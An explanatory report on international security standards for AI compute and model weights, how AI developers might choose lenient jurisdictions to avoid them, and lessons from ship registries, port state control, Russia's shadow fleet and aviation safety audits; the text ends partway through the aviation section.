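# International AI compute security standards and developers' choice of legal jurisdiction

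## How a security standard binds a developer, and how a developer can choose its law

AI compute consists of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house those chips. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model. A security standard for AI compute is a stated set of protections for the chips and weights, and someone outside the company can check whether they are in place. Some companies adopt such protections voluntarily. A state can make them a legal duty, and a group of states could agree to impose the same duty on everyone under their jurisdiction.

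Companies can partly choose which states' laws apply to them. A developer decides where to incorporate and where to build or rent compute, and each decision brings it under one state's law and partly out of another's. Regulatory arbitrage means arranging one's affairs so that the lightest of several legal regimes applies. Shipowners practise it when they register their ships in open registries, which accept owners with little or no tie to the state. How far AI developers could avoid a binding security standard in the same way depends on how much the standard would burden them and what they would lose by leaving the jurisdiction that imposes it.

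### What needs protecting, and from whom

The field's vocabulary comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building, and sorts attackers into five classes by their resources. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop one class of attacker.

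RAND concentrated on weights because a thief who has them avoids the cost of training, which is nearly all of the expense. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million. By the estimate RAND used, running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The thief can also use the model without any developer monitoring or restricting that use.

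| Level | An attacker it should stop | One measure from RAND's list |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A hobbyist hacker | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights sit only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or a disgruntled employee | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying |
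| SL4 | A leading state-sponsored group on a routine operation | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states, on a top-priority operation | Weights sit on a completely isolated network, except in production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The SL4 cap on output works because frontier weights run to terabytes. At one megabyte a second, a single terabyte takes more than eleven days to send out, which gives defenders time to notice. RAND also calls for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

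The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and it described its lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislator who wrote "SL4" into a statute would therefore be taking a side in an unresolved technical dispute, and someone would still have to turn the lists into tests that an inspector can apply.

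A developer's location affects its security, whatever the local rules. RAND mostly assumed that the thief would be foreign, but warned that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a record of operating against targets inside their own borders. It also expected that a developer would need help from national security agencies to put in place all the measures for SL5, the top security level. A developer that leaves a strict state for a lenient one may therefore face a greater threat from the local intelligence service and lose the help it needs to reach SL5.

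RAND has since extended the scheme, without replacing it, in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026). The report sets out five parallel levels for the know-how behind a model, which an employee can give away in a short conversation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to draft a technical roadmap and a standard for SL5, the top of the original scale. Its more than 50 participants include laboratory decision-makers, data centre operators and chip providers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of the 2024 report, proposes a national effort, addressed only to the United States, to bring American systems to SL5.

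### What binds across borders in late 2026

Very little binds a developer to an international security standard. As of late November 2026, no treaty obliged states to hold their data centres or developers to a security level, and governments had not agreed on a standard that such a treaty could cite. *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, a March 2026 article from United Nations University, says that international AI frameworks often serve as guiding principles and that their influence comes from coordination and legitimacy rather than enforcement.

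The agreements governments have signed are declarations. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners (Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates) adopted the San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. This aim is close to that of a security standard, but VOA's account mentions no required level of protection for data centres, no inspector and no penalty.

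The United States and China discussed a mechanism in September for notifying each other of serious AI incidents, but VOA reported in mid-November, days before their presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, that it was not yet operational. Even if it were, the US government might have few incidents to report. The Slovenian newspaper Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no American federal law requires developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary White House accord on superintelligence commits its signatories to find and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require them to notify a regulator.

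Technical standards are further along, though they bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from one of Europe's official standards bodies, is a finished sixteen-page document. A second European text, *prEN 18282* (2026), which sets out cybersecurity specifications for AI systems, was still a draft in July. In the United States, NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) show that the federal standards agency was still debating priorities for its own AI security profile at the end of April. All of these documents cover AI systems in general, so they apply to a bank's chatbot as much as to the data centers that hold frontier model weights.

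Binding law comes from individual states and the European Union. The EU imposes a cybersecurity duty on providers of the most capable models, and the United States requires licences to export advanced chips.

The talks on autonomous weapons that ended in Geneva in November 2026 suggest that a universal treaty is remote. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of more than 120 countries pushed for quick adoption of binding rules. The United States, Israel and Russia objected, and because the forum requires unanimity, the delegates gave themselves two more years to produce proposals, which may be optional. The talks stalled for lack of political will, and designs for verification do not create it. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development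 in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. That may well be right, but a state that profits from lax rules can still decline to sign.

### The grounds on which a state can act

Without a treaty, each state has to rely on its own jurisdictional hooks, the legal grounds on which it can claim authority over a company. The value of such a claim depends on the state's ability to enforce it. A state can pass laws that cover some conduct abroad, but its officers cannot search a building in another country without that country's consent.

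Territory is the strongest ground for that reason. The host state, where the data centre is located, can send in inspectors and cut off the power. Much of RAND's list consists of guards, access logs, device sweeps and staff routines, which inspectors have to check on site. But territorial jurisdiction doesn't cover a copy of the weights held in another country.

Nationality gives a state authority over companies that are incorporated or headquartered there. This authority extends to what a company does abroad, and if the company disobeys, the state can reach its directors and bank accounts. The authority is less effective over a foreign subsidiary, which is a separate legal person, and a company can change its nationality by reorganising. Registration plays a similar role for ships and space objects. The law of the registry state governs a vessel or satellite wherever it goes, and the owner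 can often choose the register.

A state can also claim authority over whoever affects its market. The EU's AI Act is the leading example in this field. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), the Act is meant to treat providers inside and outside the EU equally, and it requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative there. Some scholars read these rules as an attempt to stop providers from relocating to avoid regulation, but *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that similar opportunities to avoid it remain.

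The last way to bind a developer is through control of supply. A state whose companies make something indispensable, such as advanced chips, can attach terms to the sale that apply wherever the goods go. It doesn't matter where the buyer is incorporated, as long as it has no other supplier.

Jurisdiction based on market effects or control of supply suits access conditions, which are rules that make entry to a market, or a supply of chips or services, depend on meeting a standard. United Nations University proposes something similar when it calls for market access to require "governance passports", auditable records of how a developer trained and tested a model. If a state has no power to enter a building abroad, it can refuse to trade until the company lets an inspector in.

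### What a developer can choose separately

A developer's location is really several decisions, and each of them moves a different hook.

A developer's place of incorporation determines its home state but not where its chips are. A developer that builds a data centre is tied to the host state for years, because it cannot move the building and its grid connection when the law changes. A developer that rents compute uses chips that belong to someone else, often over a network from another country, and the data centre's operator has its own home state. One training run can therefore involve the developer's home state, the operator's home state and the host state, with no guarantee that any of them will treat the run as its responsibility. A rental contract also ends sooner than a building's useful life, so rented compute is probably the easiest part of the arrangement to move.

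The weights can be in yet another country. A developer may train a model in one country and keep copies of the weights in several others to serve customers there. An owner who puts chips on a vessel or satellite also chooses the state that registers it.

This separability is more troublesome for a security standard than for a tax. RAND distinguishes five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, public service over a network, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. It notes that a less secure copy defeats an otherwise comprehensive defence. A developer could fully meet SL4 at its main site at home but store a second copy under SL2 conditions in a state that requires no more, and a thief would target that copy. A standard that applies only to data centres on a state's own territory therefore protects that state rather poorly,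 even when they all comply.

Companies are open about weighing a country's laws when they decide where to train models. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's submission to a British consultation on AI and copyright, which describes AI development as "inherently international, with companies making strategic decisions on where to train models".

### The evasion game

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold analyse this behaviour as a game between companies and governments in *AI regulation* (2025), an article on competition, arbitrage and regulatory capture. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. If it does, each company then complies or evades. If companies evade, the regulator either tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for instance by extending its law to conduct abroad that has effects at home. A company facing stronger enforcement can still leave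 the market. According to the article, Google and Meta left China rather than comply with censorship.

A company decides whether to comply by predicting how the regulator will respond, so a threat it doesn't believe has no effect on that decision. Lancieri and colleagues expect companies to comply when evasion would leave them worse off than compliance, or when they fear that the regulator will escalate later. They expect evasion when governments lack the technical capacity or political will to close loopholes, particularly if doing so requires international cooperation.

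Governments compete for AI entrepreneurs and investment, and companies play them off against each other. The paper gives the example of the Irish privacy regulator, which it says technology companies captured to block enforcement of the EU's data protection law. A state could easily go further and share in the gains from evasion. A host state collects taxes, construction work and a local supply of compute, while much of the harm from a stolen model is likely to fall on people elsewhere. It therefore has little reason to help a foreign regulator, and some reason to advertise its refusal to developers.

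If a developer leaves a country to avoid its security standard, a thief who copies the model's weights in a lenient state can still use them against people in the country the developer left. This differs from the game in Lancieri and colleagues, where a company's withdrawal deprives a country of some technology but keeps its citizens safe from the product, as it would with a biased hiring tool. A regulator concerned with theft therefore has to care what happens after the developer leaves. This gives the developer more bargaining power than it would have with a regulator of AI products, who can let an evader go.

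The authors doubt that full worldwide harmonisation will come soon. They expect states to insist on their own rules where it matters most to them, including for compute infrastructure, while aligned countries cooperate selectively. The ten signatories of the San Francisco Declaration look like the beginnings of such a group, though so far they have agreed on a text more than on common rules.

### When moving pays: a simple condition

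The company's side of the game fits in one line. What follows is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. A firm moves out of a standard's reach if

K > m + qA

where K is the yearly cost of complying with the standard, m the yearly cost of moving, A the yearly value of the access (to customers, chips or services) that the firm could lose by moving, and q the chance of losing it. The left side is what the firm saves. The right side is what it expects to pay.

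Suppose K is $200 million, m is $100 million and A is $5 billion. Moving saves the firm $100 million a year before any penalty, which is 2% of A, so it moves only if q is below 2%. Even a weak enforcer might reach that level. If the authorities have a 20% chance of noticing the move and a 10% chance of acting if they notice, q is exactly 2% and the firm is indifferent. Now suppose A is only $50 million. The firm then risks at most $150 million, including moving costs, to save $200 million, so it moves whatever q is, and stricter enforcement can't stop it. In general, the threat of losing access can deter a move only if access is worth more than K − m.

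A stricter standard needs a more credible threat to keep firms from moving. RAND notes that cost and effort rise steeply from level to level. If a higher level doubled K to $400 million, the firm with $5 billion at stake would move at any q below 6%.

The quantities q and A are related, although the condition treats them as separate. Access worth $5 billion to a developer is usually worth a good deal to its customers too, and a government that shuts the developer out takes the product away from its own hospitals and companies. Large A may therefore come with small q, because the state with the most access to withhold can also be the most reluctant to withhold it.

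It also omits any incentives the host state offers. A subsidy of $100 million a year to firms that relocate would double the threshold in the first example, from 2% to 4%. Specialists can also lower m. Lawfare compares AI companies' choice of jurisdiction with offshore finance, where a network of firms sells the means of evasion.

A developer may still have reason to comply rather than move. Part of K protects the firm's own investment, which it loses if a thief takes its weights. If the protections saved the firm $100 million a year in expected losses, complying would cost it no more on balance than moving, and it would stay even if q were zero. This seems most likely at the lower levels, where most frontier developers might already be doing much of what the list contains, as RAND wrote in 2026 of the measures for algorithmic know-how. It is less likely at SL5, where the firm pays for the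 protections but much of the benefit goes to the public. A cautious firm may also refuse a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, even when taking that risk has the higher expected value.

A move also doesn't have to be complete. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* describes companies that operate from permissive jurisdictions and reach restrictive ones through intermediaries. A developer that can sell through a compliant reseller keeps most of A after it leaves, unless the access condition also covers the reseller's suppliers. A firm may also keep its headquarters and customers where they are and move only the rented chips, or only a copy of the weights, at a fraction of m.

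A firm can also benefit from the possibility of moving without actually moving. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that OpenAI has warned that regulatory arbitrage will move AI development to places with minimal oversight. Regulators cannot easily test such a warning, because only the firm knows its K and m. If m were $300 million, the firm in the example would never leave, but it would have just as much reason to say that it might.

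## Ship registries and port inspections

International shipping has combined binding safety standards with an almost free choice of law for most of a century. Small states earn fees from registration, so they have a reason to compete for owners, including by being lenient. Some ships moved to the laxest registers, where compliance costs least, but most of the large open registries now have respectable safety records. A likely reason is that other states inspect ships in port and detain the unsafe ones. The tankers that carry sanctioned Russian oil hardly need those states' ports and have largely escaped inspection.

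### The flag state and the genuine link

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) sets the basic rules. Under Article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. Article 92 limits a ship to one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, apart from exceptions in treaties. In return, Article 94 requires the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, says in *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters* that this framework balances the freedom of the seas against the need to avoid disorder and misuse.

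Article 91 adds that "there must exist a genuine link between the State and the ship", but the convention doesn't define the link. A strict reading would require the owner or the crew to come from the flag state, while a loose one would require only that the flag state supervise the ship.

The leading case is *The M/V "SAIGA" (No. 2) Case* (1999), a judgment of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, a small Caribbean state, but had a Cypriot owner, a Scottish manager and a Ukrainian crew. Guinea arrested the ship in October 1997 and held it for four months. When Saint Vincent sued, Guinea argued that the ship had no genuine link to Saint Vincent, so Guinea did not have to recognise the ship's nationality or answer the claim. Saint Vincent pointed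 to a local company that represented the owner, to its own supervision of the ship under the international safety conventions, and to surveys by reputable private surveyors at least once a year.

The tribunal rejected Guinea's objection. It held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration's validity. A government that believes a flag state is neglecting a ship can report the facts, and the flag state must then investigate. One judge, in a separate opinion, did not think this made the link wholly irrelevant to the grant of nationality. Even so, the judgment left foreign governments with very little recourse against a lax registry other than complaining to it.

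States had already tried to tighten the link between ships and their flag states by treaty. The United Nations (1986) convention on conditions for registration would have required flag states to ensure that their nationals had a share in either the ownership or the crewing of ships. It never entered into force because too few states ratified it.

### How open registries grew

American owners began moving ships to Panama's register in the 1920s, partly to serve alcohol on board during Prohibition and partly to avoid American crewing costs. Liberia opened its register in 1948 with American help, and Greek and American owners registered many ships there during the post-war boom in oil transport. The Marshall Islands later became a leading register too. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshallese registers on those states' behalf, so the flag states may do little of the daily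 work. Owners gain low taxes, the freedom to hire crew of any nationality and, at some registers, light oversight.

Ships registered in Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands now make up a little under half of the world fleet's carrying capacity. They accounted for 5,769 of the 16,474 port inspections in Europe and Canada in 2025, or about 35%.

Ships are under the exclusive jurisdiction of their flag states only on the high seas. A ship in a foreign port is in another state's territory, and the local authorities can board it without asking the flag state.

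### From targeting to banning

In March 1978 the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged supertanker, broke up off Brittany and spilled its cargo of crude oil. European governments had just agreed in The Hague to cooperate on ship inspections, and the wreck pushed them to go further. Fourteen countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control (Paris MoU) in January 1982. The agreement, run by an organisation of the same name, now covers 27 maritime authorities in Canada and most of coastal Europe, according to the organisation's *The Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control*. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022.

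The Memorandum is a voluntary agreement between authorities. The European Union turned the Memorandum's main rules into law for its member states. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive amending Directive 2009/16/EC on port State control* (2024) updates that law from July 2027.

Inspectors cannot check every ship, so they start with a central database that gives each one a risk profile. The profile depends on the ship's type, age and inspection history, and on the records of its flag, its owner and the body that certified it. Authorities must inspect a "Priority I" ship that calls at one of their ports, and may inspect a "Priority II" ship. A high-risk ship is due for inspection about every six months, while a low-risk ship can go up to three years without one. Only ships from flags with good records can count as low-risk, so an owner who picks a flag with a poor record faces extra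 inspections even if the ship is sound.

An inspector first checks the certificates and the general condition of the ship and crew. If there are clear grounds to suspect a problem, a more detailed inspection follows. Some ships get an expanded inspection from the start. *The Merchant Shipping (Port State Control) Regulations 2025* (2025), a British notice on the Paris rules, lists among them ships with a high-risk profile, as well as tankers, bulk carriers and passenger ships more than 12 years old.

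If the defects are serious, the port state can detain the ship until the owner repairs them. The Paris MoU's *Port State Control* (2026), its annual report for 2025, records 16,474 inspections, 9,879 of which found defects, and 688 detentions. Fire safety accounted for about 17% of all defects, the largest share of any category. A detained ship earns nothing and may miss its next cargo, so the owner starts losing money immediately, without a court having to impose a fine.

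Ships that repeatedly fail inspections lose access to all of the region's ports. According to the European Parliament's summary of the amended directive, member states must refuse entry to a ship under a low-performing flag if authorities have detained it more than twice in 36 months. The Commission proposed a 24-month period for ships under better-performing flags, according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)271*. The ban takes effect when the ship leaves the port of its third detention, and exclusion can become permanent after several bans. Bans are rare; the Paris authorities issued 19 in 2025, up from 15 the year before.

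A further rule prevents registries from selling exemption from the standards. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a registry state could refuse to ratify a safety convention and advertise the exemption to shipowners. Under the Memorandum, as printed in the Dutch treaty series *Tractatenblad* (1996), authorities must give "no more favourable treatment" to ships whose flag states have not joined a convention, so these ships still have to meet its standards in port. The amended EU directive also requires a more detailed inspection of such ships in most cases.

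Shipowners can also choose who certifies their ships. Most flag states leave much of the surveying and certification to private companies known as recognised organisations, which the Paris MoU also grades. From 2023 to 2025, inspectors traced 26 detentions to the Norwegian society DNV in 18,350 inspections, and 11 to the Bulgarian Register of Shipping in 273. A security standard for AI compute would probably rely on private auditors as well, and a developer that could choose its auditor might not need to choose a lenient state.

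### How the Paris MoU ranks flags

The Paris MoU sorts flags into a White, a Grey and a Black List by their detentions over three years. A simple comparison of detention rates would be unfair to small registers, where one or two bad ships can double the rate. The Paris MoU's *Explanatory note* (2026) therefore sets two limits that allow for chance:

upper limit = Np + 0.5 + 1.645√(Np(1 − p))

lower limit = Np − 0.5 − 1.645√(Np(1 − p))

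N is the number of inspections. The yardstick p is the detention rate that the members tolerate, which they have set at 7%. The square root is the standard deviation of the number of detentions a flag would have if each inspection had a 7% chance of detention. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence in a one-sided test, and the 0.5 corrects for detentions coming in whole numbers. A flag with more detentions than the upper limit goes on the Black List, one with fewer than the lower limit goes on the White List, and the rest go on the Grey List.

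For 1,000 inspections, Np is 70 and the square root is about 8.07. Multiplying that root by 1.645 gives 13.3, so the limits are about 84 and 56. The formula also reproduces the published figures. For Barbados's 957 inspections it gives 80.5 and 53.5, and the annual report lists 80 and 54. For Panama's 5,731 inspections it gives 433 and 369, the same as published. Panama had 338 detentions, 31 below the lower limit, and so made the White List.

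The Grey List covers a wider range of detention rates for flags with few inspections. A flag with 100 inspections is Grey at any rate from 3% to 11%, while one with 5,000 is Grey only from about 6.4% to 7.6%. Tunisia is therefore on the Grey List with 5 detentions in 31 inspections, a rate of 16%, while Saint Kitts and Nevis is on the Black List at 11%, because chance is less likely to explain a high rate over its 372 inspections. A flag with fewer than 30 inspections gets no grade.

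The benchmark is also lenient. The actual detention rate over the three years was about 4%, so a flag with an average record easily qualifies for the White List if it has enough ships. In the current edition, 40 flags are White, 19 Grey and 10 Black.

According to the Paris MoU's *White, Grey and Black List* page, the present lists are valid until 6 July 2027, when a new method will replace the current one to match the amended EU directive. The directive uses the categories high, medium and low performance, as the Tokyo MOU, the equivalent body for Asia and the Pacific, already does. The Paris MoU's *Information on new RO performance calculation* sets out the new test for recognised organisations, which it describes as consistent with the one for flags. Organisations with a below-average detention rate are placed in the top category, and those with at least twice the average rate are placed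 in the lowest. Separate criteria apply to organisations with few inspections.

If the same thresholds applied to flags today, the Marshall Islands, at 3.2%, would be rated high, while Liberia, at 4.4%, and Panama, at 5.9%, would drop to medium. All ten flags on the Black List would be rated low. The new test would be stricter on the largest registers than the current one, and it would replace a fixed standard with an average that changes every year.

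### Whether competition lowered standards

Several famous oil spills came from ships under open flags. The Torrey Canyon and the Amoco Cadiz were registered in Liberia, the Erika in Malta and the Prestige in the Bahamas. All three flags are now on the White List, but their registries were not always seen as respectable. Four wrecks are too few to generalize from.

Elizabeth DeSombre's *Flagging Standards* (2006) argues that competition between registries led to a race to the middle. New registries attracted owners by setting low standards, and some then raised them when ports, labour unions and industry bodies began to exclude or penalise their ships. Her explanation depends on exclusion, because it means a registry's customers lose something if the registry doesn't improve.

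Pierre Cariou, Maximo Mejia and François-Charles Wolff (2008) studied about 4,000 ship inspections by the Swedish maritime authority between 1996 and 2001, and estimated that the number of defects on a ship fell by about 63% from one inspection to the next. This is probably an overestimate, because inspectors pick ships that look bad, and a ship inspected at its worst will tend to look better next time even if little is repaired. They also could not count owners who responded by sending their ships elsewhere.

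The inspection bodies' own claims call for more caution. According to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*, the casualty rate in the Asia-Pacific region has fallen and correlates strongly with the detention rate, which the Tokyo MoU takes as proof that its inspections work. But ships also became newer and navigation equipment improved over the same years, and two trends can correlate without either causing the other. In Europe, the Paris MoU's detention rate has worsened, from 3.86% in 2023 to 4.18% in 2025, and is well above its pre-pandemic level. The Paris MoU looked for a particular type of defect that would explain the increase and found none.

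The flag records are clearer. These are the Paris results for 2023 to 2025, with the rates worked out from the published counts:

| Flag | Inspections | Detentions | Rate | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (traditional register) | 457 | 8 | 1.8% | White |
| Bahamas | 1,604 | 40 | 2.5% | White |
| Malta | 3,637 | 101 | 2.8% | White |
| Marshall Islands | 5,166 | 167 | 3.2% | White |
| Liberia | 6,319 | 276 | 4.4% | White |
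| Panama | 5,731 | 338 | 5.9% | White |
| Palau | 517 | 60 | 11.6% | Black |
| Comoros | 254 | 59 | 23.2% | Black |
| Tanzania | 205 | 59 | 28.8% | Black |
| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, calls the distinction between open and traditional registers "unhelpful" in its *Shipping Industry Flag State Performance Table* (2026). It has an interest in that conclusion because its members benefit from a free choice of flag. The conclusion is still largely right about the biggest registers, although Panama's detention rate is more than three times Germany's. *From Flags of Convenience to Flags of Deceit* (2025), an article in a leading international law journal, likewise finds that worries about whether open registries can control distant, foreign-owned ships have largely subsided.

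The bad records are concentrated in small registers. The ten flags on the Black List account for about 5% of inspections but a fifth of detentions. Registers did compete on leniency, but this seems to have attracted only a small part of the market. Owners of valuable ships that call regularly at European ports have little reason to choose a flag that attracts inspectors. The owner of an old ship with few years left may do better with a cheap flag and an occasional detention.

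Large registers can also be downgraded. Kaikoumu's *The Paris MoU Committee approved at its 57th meeting* (2024) notes that Panama fell to the Grey List in 2023 and stayed there in 2024, so its ships lost their low-risk status. Panama is now back on the White List. The downgrade may have prompted it to tighten its register, but the inspection counts alone can't show that.

A flag's grade also depends on which of its ships an authority inspects. Sierra Leone is Grey in Europe, with a detention rate of 6%. The Tokyo MOU's *Flag Performance List* (2026) places it among the low performers, with 163 detentions in 1,197 inspections, or 14%. Its worse ships may be the ones that trade in Asia.

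### The tankers that stay away

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments restricted trade in Russian oil. Russia responded by using a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners. Counts of its ships differ. The EU had sanctioned 444 by October 2025 and nearly 700 by July 2026, while a Ukrainian government register listed 1,404 in May, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU forces board suspected Russian shadow fleet tanker in Mediterranean, Kallas says* (2026). Morgan (2026) estimates in *Russia's Shadow Fleet Meets British Enforcement* that the fleet carries about 75% of Russia's sanctioned crude exports.

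Some tanker owners change flags often. The Boracay had been on the registers of Gabon, the Marshall Islands and Mongolia before French forces stopped it in September 2025, according to hirado.hu's *Szabadon engedték a francia hatóságok a feltartóztatott orosz tankerhajót* (2025). By then it was flying the flag of Benin. French prosecutors opened a case because the crew could not produce papers proving the ship's nationality and had refused to obey orders. The ship left about a week later. The Maritime Executive's *Third Shadow-Fleet Tanker Hit by Suspected Ukrainian Drone-Boat Attack* (2025) reports that another tanker, the Dashan, moved from Gabon to the Comoros and then began flying a false flag. An owner who uses a false flag claims a nationality that no state has granted, which costs even less than a cheap registry.

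European governments have pressed the registries, with some success. In June 2026 Cameroon struck about 35 ships off its register after sustained European diplomacy. One was the Smyrtos, which had loaded around 101,400 tonnes of crude at the Russian port of Ust-Luga. Days after it sailed, British marines and police boarded it in the English Channel. According to Morgan, the boarding was possible because the ship had lost its flag. Article 110 of the Law of the Sea Convention lets a warship stop a vessel that it reasonably suspects of having no nationality. Foreign warships generally cannot stop a ship with a valid flag, however lax the registry, because the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

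A registry can do an evader real harm by striking its ship off, but only if the registry state is willing to act. Cameroon did so under diplomatic pressure, not because a court had found its link to the tankers insufficient. The *Saiga* judgment would have given little support to a legal challenge on that ground. An owner whose ship is struck off can also look for another registry before the next voyage.

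Boarding a ship doesn't always stop it for good. British authorities held the Smyrtos, which was in British waters and subject to British police powers. In November, EU forces boarded the Midag in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false and let it sail on, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). The ship had loaded at the Russian port of Kozmino in May as the Midas, under Panama's flag. Its owner renamed it after American sanctions, and by July it was falsely claiming Zimbabwe's flag. On 1 December, Spanish commandos boarded the Soufia 1 off Oman. The Straits Times' *EU naval force boards vessel in Indian Ocean* reports that it had no flag, carried only ballast and also continued its voyage.

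Infokava's *EU boards a Russian "shadow fleet" tanker in the Arabian Sea* (2026) cites a Reuters report that European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected shadow fleet tankers since January. That is equivalent to about 2% of the nearly 700 sanctioned ships. An owner can treat a risk that low as a business expense, especially as French authorities counted 10 to 15 of these tankers passing Brittany every day in 2025.

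Port state control has little effect on this trade. A typical cargo goes from a Russian Baltic port to a refinery in India. Russia has no wish to detain the ship, and Indian inspectors could check its safety but have no duty to enforce European sanctions. On the way, the ship can pass the coasts of a dozen Paris MoU countries without entering any of their ports. The Paris MoU says in its annual report that such ships fall outside its regular system and may be substandard, which puts the coasts they pass at risk.

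For a tanker that trades only between Russia and India, the access at stake (A in the condition K > m + qA) is close to zero. Changing flags costs little, so m is small too. A stricter inspection in Rotterdam would therefore not affect the owner's decision. Denying access can even reduce what governments know about ships. The EU bars ships on its sanctions list from its ports, so port inspectors there don't get to examine them.

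Some ships flying false flags do enter port. Maritime Professional's *Paris MoU Tackles Fraudulent Certificates* (2026) reports that the Paris MoU authorities are preparing common guidance on ships with fraudulent registrations and certificates because the number of such ships is growing. The guidance can help inspectors only when a suspicious ship comes into port.

### A data centre makes no port calls

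Port states have power over foreign merchant ships because the ships must enter their territory to trade. A data centre, by contrast, can serve foreign customers over a network while the building, the chips and the stored weights stay in the host state. A foreign regulator can block the service, but it cannot send inspectors into the data centre, and it can learn almost nothing from the model's answers about how well the operator protects the weights. Even a data centre on a ship could stay away from foreign ports for long periods.

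The nearest substitute for a port call is for a government to block a developer's products until the developer admits inspectors. This would work much like a ban from European ports, except that the inspectors would need the host state's consent, whereas a port state never needs the flag state's. Blocking a model is also slower than detaining a ship. It is cruder too, since a port authority can hold a single ship for three days over a faulty fire door, while blocking a model cuts off every customer who uses it.

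Chip deliveries are another possible substitute, because new chips cross borders and the state that controls their supply can inspect the buyer's site before approving a shipment. But a chip arrives only once and can run for years, while a ship returns to port every few weeks. If the operator lets its security lapse after delivery, the supplier state can refuse future orders or maintenance, but it can't hold the chips until the defect is fixed, as a port state can hold a ship.

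The statistics would not transfer well either. Few host states have enough large AI data centres to supply 30 inspections in three years. With 30 inspections, the Paris formula's upper limit would be 4.9, so a state could have 4 failures, a rate of 13%, and remain Grey. That may be tolerable for ships, because the inspector can order repairs before the vessel sails. Repairs to a data centre cannot undo the theft of model weights, and one bad site could be enough to lose a model. An AI scheme would therefore have to judge each site individually, using the host state's grade at most to help decide which sites to inspect first.

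Port inspectors also enforce agreed standards, set out in conventions that most flag states have ratified. The rule against more favourable treatment extends the same requirements to ships from the remaining states. If governments agreed on a comparable convention for AI compute, a group of states with large markets could copy this rule and hold developers from non-signatory states to the same security level as their own developers.

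The rule would not reach a developer that does without those markets. A company that trains models for its own use, or sells only to the host government and friendly states, is in much the same position as a tanker sailing from Ust-Luga to India, except that the company would not have to pass other countries' coasts.

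## Grading whole states in aviation and finance, and the proposal to do so for AI

Aviation authorities learn much less from inspecting a foreign airliner at the gate than port inspectors learn from boarding a foreign ship, because the airline trains its pilots and overhauls its engines at home. Financial regulators cannot look into a foreign bank's customer files. Both depend on the other state's supervisors, so governments in both fields grade those supervisors. A bad grade affects every company the state supervises, even the careful ones.

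A regulator is in the same position with a foreign data centre. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed that an international body should grade states on their oversight of AI, and that other states should restrict trade with those that fail.

### Audits, ratings and bans in aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards for air travel and audits how well its members enforce them. The auditors check whether a state has adequate aviation laws, licenses crews and operators properly, and follows up on safety problems. They don't certify airlines. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), ICAO publishes each state's results, and other governments decide whether to act on them. ICAO is more likely to send help than to punish. After it audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, experts from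 Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train local staff.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) attaches consequences to ICAO's standards. It assesses the aviation authority of any country whose airlines fly to the United States, have applied to do so, or sell seats jointly with American airlines. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* set out two ratings. Category 1 countries supervise their airlines in line with ICAO standards, while Category 2 countries do not, for instance because they lack the necessary laws, qualified inspectors or proper records.

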